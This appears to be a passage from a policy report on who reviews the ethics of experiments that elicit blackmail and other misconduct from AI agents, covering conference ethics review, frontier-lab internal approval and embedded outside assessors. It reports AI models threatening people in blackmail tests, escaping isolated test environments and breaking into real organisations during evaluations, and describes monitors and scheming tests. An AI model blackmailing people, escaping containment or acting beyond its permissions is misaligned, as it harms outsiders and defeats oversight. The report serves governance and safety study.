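A conference can review the ethics of any of the five variants of the blackmail test once a paper is submitted, because it controls what it publishes. The experiment need not involve a human subject or a pathogen. A group that ran Variant A, the test in an invented company, without approaching any committee may therefore face its first ethics review when it submits the results. Even if the reviewer objects, the group can usually post the paper online.

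Language-model researchers often publish at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These conferences have similar codes of ethics, and ICML adapted its rules from those of NeurIPS.

### What authors declare

Every NeurIPS paper must include a checklist that covers subjects including research ethics and societal impact. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" answer to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. The handbook also contains the conference's code of ethics, which authors must follow.

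The code's rule on human participants covers interactions "between a technical system and human participants" as well as contact with the researchers. It therefore clearly applies to Variant B, even if participants exchange messages only with the AI agent. It is less clear whether the rule applies to Variant D, because strangers who receive an agent's threats never agreed to participate. Authors must follow their institution's procedures, such as IRB review. If there is no formal process, they can use an informal equivalent, such as review by their peers.

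The rules on data are the relevant ones for Variant C. Authors who build a dataset from real people's data should ask those people for explicit consent or explain why they could not. A group that used a donated mailbox would have to explain why it had not asked the donor's correspondents for consent.

NeurIPS asks authors to say whether somebody could use their work for harmful deception, such as fraud or harassment. Models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use". The code gives the example of requiring users to accept a code of conduct, which would not stop somebody who wanted the Variant E model for extortion. The code also asks authors to share enough for others to reproduce their results, which can include model weights. The group could probably meet both requirements by giving the weights only to laboratories whose identity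 it had checked.

ICML's *Research Ethics* asks for evidence that human-subjects research followed the home institution's procedures for IRB approval "or was eligible for an exemption". It is more lenient than NeurIPS on misuse, since authors need not fully address risks from general-purpose methods that others might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This exception would help a group that produced only a script for scoring transcripts, but it would not help much with Variant E, because extortion is an obvious use for a model trained to blackmail. ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act where it applies, so a group that ran Variant D in Europe should expect questions about whether its live test was exempt research.

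At ICLR, authors must acknowledge the code of ethics when they submit, but the ethics statement itself is optional. ICLR suggests including one if a paper involves, for example, human subjects or "potentially harmful insights". Its code requires people who make harm an intentional part of a system to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. Variant E could defend training the harmful behaviour as a way to help others learn to detect it, but would still have to justify releasing it to everyone.

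Authors who submit to ACL conferences complete a checklist that asks about potential risks and about ethics approval for collecting data from people. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, organisers have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains.

### From a flag to a decision

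If the group submits Variant E to NeurIPS, a technical reviewer or the area chair overseeing the paper's reviews can flag it as a possible violation of the code. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and scheduled the main round for two weeks in July. The authors can respond to the anonymous comments but cannot submit a revised paper during the response period.

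The ethics reviewers' comments go to the technical reviewers and area chair, who consider them, but the ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication. Its penalties include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions, so a university might first hear of a live-agent experiment from a conference.

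ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, in which ethics chairs check each ethics flag before assigning an ethics reviewer. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells the reviewer to look for an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. Variant A would probably pass, since researchers at companies and universities have published many experiments like it. Comparing experiments with current norms is a poor way to catch a harmful practice that has become common, although the guidelines acknowledge that norms evolve.

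A paper's subject alone does not justify flagging it for ethics review. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) warned reviewers against assuming that every study with human annotators, or every dataset on a sensitive topic with possible dual uses, needs a full ethics review. A reviewer would make this mistake by flagging Variant A because its title mentioned blackmail, but would have a better case for flagging Variant E because anybody could download the weights.

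ACL's guidance on such a case is inconsistent. Its *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* limits the ethics chairs to issues "in the execution of the research", which would seem to exclude later misuse, but then lists dual use among the issues reviewers may raise. In one of its example reviews, about software that could expose people's sexual orientation, the fictional reviewer concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. A real reviewer could recommend the same for the blackmail model.

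It is hard to find out how conferences have treated specific papers on AI deception. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions, and it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. NeurIPS published *AM-Bench*, the Toronto-led study of misconduct by simulated office agents, but publication alone does not show whether a reviewer flagged it. NeurIPS's statistics sort flags into broad areas such as privacy and have no category for deception. ICLR would be the best place to look for a case, because it also publishes the reviews of papers it rejects.

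### How often reviewers flag papers

Conferences send only a small share of papers to ethics reviewers. The NeurIPS figures below come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and from NeurIPS (2023). NAACL, the North American ACL conference, reported its own figures.

| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
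| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| NAACL 2021, main track | 1,797 | 143 | 8.0% |

At ACL Rolling Review, about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports 107 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. ICLR has grown rapidly, so the share of flagged submissions has probably risen less steeply than the count.

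*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers had no apparent ethical issue. In 2021, some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged, and the chairs found some of these by searching submissions for terms connected with surveillance, biometric data and withdrawn datasets. Such a search would not find a blackmail experiment unless "blackmail" were added to the search terms.

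Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023). Random flagging would produce an average overlap of less than one paper, so the committees did share some idea of what to flag.

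Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often than the committees did. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues give imply that, among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an issue in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. They therefore agreed about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half if they had answered at random at the same rates.

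Ethics review at NeurIPS rarely had serious consequences for papers. In the 2021 main track, NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical concerns, and all eight met the conditions. It rejected another on ethical grounds because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. In the 2022 datasets and benchmarks track, ethics reviewers confirmed issues in 31 of 81 flagged papers, and the chairs considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. That track matters here because researchers could submit a new set of blackmail scenarios to it as a benchmark.

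NAACL imposed conditions on seven papers in 2021. According to the *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, most of these included requests to clarify how the authors had handled human-subjects research and IRB procedures. Such requests would have been useful for Variant B but would not have addressed misuse of a released model.

### Security conferences

Computer security researchers have long run experiments that can harm people who never agreed to take part, and their conferences now have stricter ethics requirements for authors. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers from the field's four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013, and both it and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up research ethics committees in 2022.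 The IEEE conference had accepted the University of Minnesota's paper on flawed Linux patches the year before. Nine interviewees mentioned that paper when explaining the new rules, although one thought it had only sped up a change that was already happening.

These committees work much like those at NeurIPS. One or two members examine a flagged paper, ask the authors questions and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. In 2025 USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members, which two interviewees considered effective.

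The conferences differ more in what they require authors to write. In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, primarily because the section was missing. For 2026 the conference requires a stakeholder-based analysis on a separate page, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025).

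*Ethics in Security and Privacy 2* (Li, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces part of the rule. Authors must consider "all possible stakeholders", including companies, society at large and the research team. They must describe how the research procedures may have affected each stakeholder, and how publication may affect them now and later.

This rule suits Variant D better than the US definition of a human subject does. A group that discards the replies to its agent's threats might persuade a review board that the recipients are only bystanders, but they are still stakeholders, so the group would have to describe how the threats may have affected them, and probably also the spouses or employers who read the forwarded emails. A group running Variant E would have to discuss the people a later user might blackmail. Even a group running Variant A would have to consider whether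 publishing the scenario could harm anyone, though a short answer should be enough.

A thorough analysis still cannot repair a badly designed experiment. USENIX has abolished major revisions for 2026, so an accepted paper gets at most two weeks of supervised changes after review. In that time, researchers can rewrite a section or agree to restrict access to a model, but they can hardly repeat a study safely.

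### Review after the experiment

The delay matters most for Variant D. If the agent has already threatened a stranger, rejecting the paper may discourage the next group from doing the same, but it doesn't help the stranger. The security researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed similarly said that authors can often still tell a company about a flaw in its software while their paper is under review, but cannot change how they treated participants.

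Conference review may still come in time for Variant E, because the main danger begins when the group releases the weights. If the group waits for the conference's decision, an ethics reviewer can recommend restrictions before the release. Unlike a US review board, the reviewer is allowed to consider what a criminal might do with the model. But the group may not wait. NeurIPS and ICLR both accept papers already online as preprints, and a group can release the weights on the same day it posts one.

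Conference review does not cover work that nobody submits. The rerun of Anthropic's blackmail scenarios on 22 models, for example, was posted on LessWrong. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees played down the problem of rejected work appearing elsewhere, saying that such publications have little impact and do not help an academic career. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to influence researchers who want jobs. It is less reassuring about Variant E, because a blackmailer can use downloaded weights whether or not a good conference accepted the paper.

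Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another conference, where new reviewers may not notice the problem. One interviewee had seen a leading security conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

Nishi and colleagues traced 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that later reappeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the ethical concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 papers (17%) showed changes to the relevant methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details, restricting access to data or adding IRB review. In the 25 review histories that the researchers read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

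Ethics review may have failed in fewer than 83% of cases. Some of the flags were probably groundless, as many were at NeurIPS, and authors were right to change nothing in response to those. Ethics reviewers also often ask only for a better discussion of the risks, so for some of the 153 papers with rewritten text, the rewrite may have been all the reviewer wanted. The sample also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. The study does show that authors seldom redo the work in response to a flag on a rejected paper, so a group that had run Variant D badly would be more likely to rewrite its account of the experiment than to repeat it with a safer email tool.

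### Whether expected review changes behaviour

Defenders of conference review can reply that researchers plan their experiments with publication in mind. A doctoral student who knows that USENIX Security will ask about everyone affected has a reason to disconnect the agent's email tool before the experiment starts. ACL makes a modest version of this argument, suggesting that clear rules in a call for papers may deter submissions with straightforward problems, such as not disclosing what annotators were paid.

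Interviews provide some support. More than half of Hantke and colleagues' 20 interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers. A senior researcher said that researchers could no longer do some questionable studies that had been possible 15 years earlier. But people who care about ethics are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Two junior researchers also admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section.

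Conferences may also have influenced institutions. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, conference rules helped create reviews that can take place before an experiment. The claim comes from the people who ran the NeurIPS process, though, and the institutions might have done some of this anyway.

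In the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, the share of papers flagged for ethics review fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The conference's ethics chairs took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but reviewers may instead have become more selective about what they flagged.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers do not seek advice early even when it is available. Two senior interviewees recalled a service that answered authors' ethical questions about their papers. The organisers closed it because few people used it, and because authors who most need an ethics committee may not realise that their work raises ethical questions. A group that regards its live agent as a purely technical test could easily make that mistake.

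Expecting an ethics review therefore probably leads researchers to improve some experiments, especially when they know in advance exactly what they must explain. The interviews and statistics do not show how often this happens. Measuring that would require comparing how researchers designed experiments before and after a conference changed its rules.

### When conferences ask for IRB approval

Conferences often rely on a university board's ethics review of a study, but the board may have had no authority to conduct one. For Variant D, a US board might decide that the recipients are not human subjects. The group could then truthfully tell ICML that it had followed its university's procedures. If the reviewer accepted the board's letter without looking further, nobody would have considered whether it was acceptable to threaten strangers.

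Something similar may have happened with the Minnesota paper. The conference accepted it, although by one account peer reviewers had sent the researchers to a review board, which found that the study involved no human subjects.

Conferences have practical reasons for not requiring ethics approval. Luccioni and colleagues explained that NeurIPS did not require IRB review in 2022 because access to IRBs varies greatly between countries. ACL Rolling Review gives "There is no documentation of IRB approval for this research" as an example of a bad ethics review, since the term applies only to certain research with a US connection. It advises reviewers to ask instead whether authors who studied human participants had worked with an ethics review board. That wording is fairer to researchers outside the US, but a group that studies only a language model can still answer that the question does not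 apply.

ICLR's code comes closer to avoiding the problem. Where a study involves human subjects, the need for approval "should be assessed and reported", so a reviewer can at least examine the authors' reasoning. NeurIPS's provision for informal review could also help, but it applies only where "no formal process exists". A US university has a formal process, even if it ends with a letter saying that the board has no jurisdiction, so it is unclear whether the group would then need to ask its peers for an informal review.

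The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, another of the four leading security conferences, addresses the problem most directly. Its 2026 rules do not strictly require IRB approval, but they ask authors to reason about ethics beyond what a board requires. Under such rules, Variant D could include the board's letter but would still have to explain why the researchers let the agent write to strangers.

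## Internal review at frontier labs

Frontier labs publish many of their elicitation experiments on their own websites without conference review, so a lab's own staff may be the only people who consider the ethics of such an experiment before it is published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published long documents on how they decide whether a model is safe to release. They have published far less about who decides whether an experiment on that model can go ahead, and none of them appears to have a public rule that sends every elicitation experiment to a reviewer. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff who wanted to run Variant A, the blackmail test in an invented company, would need several approvals or none.

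### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's public plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The company sets thresholds, such as a model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and lists the precautions it will take once a model crosses them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to access controls, security measures and automated filters for models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Once a model reaches a separate threshold for high-stakes sabotage, Anthropic will publish details of the model's capabilities and how the company monitors it.

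OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework are also organised around what models can do. A capability threshold doesn't distinguish Variant A from Variant D, in which the agent can email strangers, if the group runs both on the same model.

If anything, these frameworks lead companies to run more elicitation experiments, because the obvious way to find out whether a model will sabotage its developer's work is to give it an opportunity to do so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company arranged for outside organisations to test GPT-5 for scheming, deception and attempts to escape oversight as it prepared to release the model. Those tests informed the company's judgement of the model, but a capability threshold does not determine whether the tests themselves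 were acceptable.

Frameworks matter more for Variant E, the release of a model trained to blackmail, because they can affect whether a company publishes weights. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to test whether a malicious user could bring them up to the "High" level of its framework in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. A model that is good only at extortion might not reach a threshold designed for those dangers.

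### Approval of risky experiments

The published measures closest to approval of individual experiments followed a series of accidents in 2026. Anthropic reviewed old transcripts and found three cybersecurity evaluations in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems, a different organisation each time. It published the findings in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. In each case, a test became a live-agent experiment that affected people outside the company.

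In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reported that both companies then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company restarted most of this training with a new automated monitor, but kept some high-risk environments closed until it could review them manually. An environment is the simulated setting in which the model works, including its tools and network connections. Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

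A manual review of this kind would probably catch the working email tool in Variant D. Unlike a conference ethics review, it could also happen before the agent had written to anybody. But it mainly checks containment, so a reviewer who finds that the messages in Variant A go to a log file has little left to check. Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear to have published comparable procedures for their own experiments.

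Published experiments can also show what approval researchers obtained. Anthropic's account of its 2025 blackmail study stressed that the people and organisations in the scenarios were fictional and that no real person was involved or harmed. The main text describes no approval process, so readers learn about as much about approval from it as from Rivasseau's SPEBank study.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, tested whether training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Its risks differ from those of the blackmail study because, like Variant E, it changes a model's behaviour through training. The researchers used a small research model, which limits the damage if somebody copies or misuses the result. University researchers can take the same precaution without asking a committee.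 A published method might still work on a larger model, though, so somebody has to decide how much of it to publish.

### Review before publication

OpenAI has published some of its terms for outside organisations that test its models. In 2025 it said that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything. It also treats a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the proposed publication date. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial academic results from confidentiality if researchers obtained them with a publicly available version of the model.

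A university group that ran Variant A on an unreleased model under the first set of terms would therefore need OpenAI's permission even to report that the model had sent a threat. The company would check for errors and for its own secrets, while a conference ethics reviewer would care more about whether the experiment or its publication could hurt somebody else.

A company could use the same step to keep a dangerous method out of print. That would be a stronger check on downstream harm than a US review board can provide, since under the Common Rule boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of new knowledge as risks. But the company could also withhold findings that embarrass it, and readers would have difficulty telling the two cases apart unless the researchers were free to say that the company had intervened.

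The published terms apply to outsiders. Labs presumably also check their own employees' papers, but none of the four companies appears to have published its criteria for approving or rejecting a paper on AI deception.

### Research on people

Microsoft Research has an ethics review programme for studies involving people, similar to a university's IRB. Variant B, where paid participants talk with the agent, is the sort of project it would review. Google DeepMind has also used an internal research ethics committee for behavioural studies. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published the rules of a comparable programme. A company without its own board can pay an independent one or rely on a university partner's board.

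A company review board that uses the Common Rule's definition has no more authority over Variant A than a university board does, though the company can write a broader rule for its own staff. The company may also be free to do less, because the Common Rule does not automatically cover a study that the company funds itself and that no federal agency regulates.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what outsiders and its own staff understand about its systems. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm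 Accenture.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

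Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published soon afterwards, showed how much a company can remove from an outside assessment. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which was broader than the terms it had announced for embedded staff. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and, as far as it could, listed the important evidence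 it had been unable to discuss.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether evaluations can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
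- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on an assessment of the systems that monitor models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
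- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

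Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

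Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it cannot publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

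In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scope of the assessments. Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

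OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible organisations, but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

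### Whether the assessors review experiments

Most of this outside work examines models and the companies' claims about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is typical. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had to justify its judgement of the models, but no experiment depended on METR's approval.

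Transluce comes closer because it reviews the evaluations themselves. If OpenAI had run Variant A last spring and Transluce had received the scenario and transcripts, its staff might have found that the model had recognised the test, or that the scoring missed polite threats. This review would be scientifically useful, but it would take place after the experiment, to assess how well the test measured deception. If OpenAI had run Variant D, Transluce could have described a threat to a stranger in its report, subject to the publication terms, but could not have stopped the agent from sending it.

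METR runs its own elicitation experiments as part of its work at OpenAI. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, METR chooses its priorities and experiments within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Under this arrangement, METR does the research and OpenAI can set conditions before a test begins.

OpenAI's gpt-oss work is the clearest published case of outsiders reviewing a lab's experiment. OpenAI invited assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks because few organisations outside the major labs could have repeated the training. Their recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which suggestions it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting others, so readers know more about this review than about most university committees' decisions. But OpenAI chose to hold the review, set the questions and decided how to use the answers.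 The assessors were also improving an estimate of how dangerous the model could become, rather than deciding whether anyone should create a dangerous version.

In early 2026, Google also gave the outside evaluator METR access to its most capable internal models, as part of a pilot with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft did not take part. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, so it too concerned models and safeguards.

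### Lab and university review compared

The table compares US university committees with the labs' arrangements. It describes typical cases, because universities differ and the labs publish little about their internal decisions.

| | US university committees | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Human subjects for an IRB; certain biological research for a dual-use committee | A model's capabilities for a safety framework; at Anthropic, also some high-risk training environments |
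| Decision-maker | A committee of at least five people | Company staff and executives |
| Speed | Varies with the university and the type of review | No published figures; probably faster |
| Expertise | Strong on participants or pathogens, often weak on language models | Strong on language models, less certain on participants |
| Independence | Mostly university employees; an IRB needs one outside member | Company employees, with advice from outside assessors |
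| Public record | Papers often mention approval; committee files usually stay private | Some papers and risk reports; assessors' reports with redactions |
| Sanction | Committees can stop covered work; federal agencies can withhold money | Managers can stop any work; assessors can publish criticism or complain to executives |

Variant A has no compulsory reviewer in either column. In Variant D, a US board has no power over the experiment if it decides the email recipients are only bystanders. A lab manager's power is broader, because the manager can disconnect the email tool without first deciding whether anyone is a human subject. But the manager can also choose not to, and no regulation sets out when the manager must.

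### Expertise, speed and security

The labs' best argument for internal review is that their staff know the systems. A reviewer at the company can inspect the code that handles an agent's messages, look at how the same model behaved in earlier tests and ask the engineers who trained it. Experts invited by a university board may have no access to an unreleased model. OpenAI has given some outside testers models with fewer safeguards and let others read a model's raw reasoning, in both cases under security controls. A volunteer committee that meets monthly would struggle to provide such controls.

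Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI halted training runs soon after the incidents of summer 2026, without waiting for an outside body to establish its authority. By October Anthropic was cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, according to the headline of a TechCrunch report that Сизов links to. This rule on live-agent experiments is stricter than any that a US university is known to have adopted. It would rule out most versions of Variant D and make the tests somewhat less realistic.

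These examples also show the limits of the argument, because Anthropic's engineers were experts before July and their models still broke into three organisations. The company found out only when it later reviewed its transcripts. Outside suppliers owned some of the test environments, so people who knew the model well did not necessarily know the network around it. Ethics review is supposed to happen before an accident, so quick action afterwards, though valuable, does not replace it.

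Security is a good reason to keep some material inside the company. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses in training, are commercially sensitive. On-site assessors can examine such material without copying it to a university server. The case for keeping material inside the company is much weaker for Variant A when the group uses a public model and an invented mailbox, since there may be nothing secret to protect.

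### Conflicts of interest and secrecy

A company that reviews its own experiments has a financial interest in the outcome, because the results might delay a valuable model or help sell it. Individual researchers have different incentives, because a study attracts far more attention when the model threatens somebody than when it behaves. Universities face similar pressures from grants and publicity, but they rarely own the model under test.

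Embedded assessors are meant to reduce the conflict. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR cannot do this because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges wrote that the standards for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

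The organisations have partial answers. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay assessors but says that payment never depends on the result. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is better evidence of independence than any of these policies, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion while working with the company.

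Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their questions, whereas Anthropic granted METR its access and could presumably end it. Anthropic's October terms, which came after Gyges's September argument, protect METR's right to publish but do not give it control over what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

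Publication terms can also limit an assessor's usefulness, even if nobody vetoes a report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less clearly necessary for a finding that a company ran a careless experiment last year, because that experiment can no longer be fixed.

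Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask why it had redacted parts of METR's November assessment. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, saying that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

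Anthropic's defence is reasonable for details of how it trains its models, but it does not explain why labs say so little about how elicitation experiments are approved. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail scenario. It could also have named the people who approved the study, or said that no approval was required, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

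## Whether unclear authority delays or deters university work

A researcher who is unsure which body can review an elicitation experiment will typically lose about two weeks finding out, and can often avoid this delay by applying early. Nobody knows whether the uncertainty stops some experiments altogether. No one appears to have counted abandoned projects, and the best evidence that researchers hold back from testing AI models concerns a different fear, that the company will close their account.

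Unclear authority could hinder research. A group might wait weeks for a board to decide that it has no authority, or write an application that it never needed. It might drop the project because it fears blame if something goes wrong. Or a partner or funder might insist on an approval that no committee has the power to give. Only the waiting leaves much of a public record, because many institutional review board (IRB) offices publish their review times.

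### Waiting for a determination

A researcher can resolve most doubts about a board's authority by asking the board, but the request may have to be formal. According to Utah State University's *Review Timelines & Processes*, filing for a formal determination is the only way to learn whether a project needs a full application. Staff there sometimes give informal advice, but they don't make determinations by phone or email. A group planning Variant A, the blackmail test in an invented company, would have to file for a determination even if the test turned out not to need a full application.

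IRB offices seldom publish how long they take to decide that a project is not human-subjects research. The closest commonly reported figure is the time taken to grant an exemption, which also usually requires staff to check an application against a set of definitions. The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP, 2022) reported a median of 12 days to an exemption in 2021 for the academic organisations it accredits.

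Three universities have published more recent figures. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* compares the university's figures with AAHRPP's medians for 2022. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* covers its medical campus, and UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, publishes monthly medians. The table shows the median number of days to a decision, or the lowest and highest medians where an office reports several periods.

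| Office and period | Exemption | Expedited approval | Full-board approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAHRPP, academic organisations, 2021 | 12 | 22 | 43.5 |
| AAHRPP medians for 2022, as given by Indiana University | 10 | 18 | 42 |
| Indiana University, July 2024 to March 2025 | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
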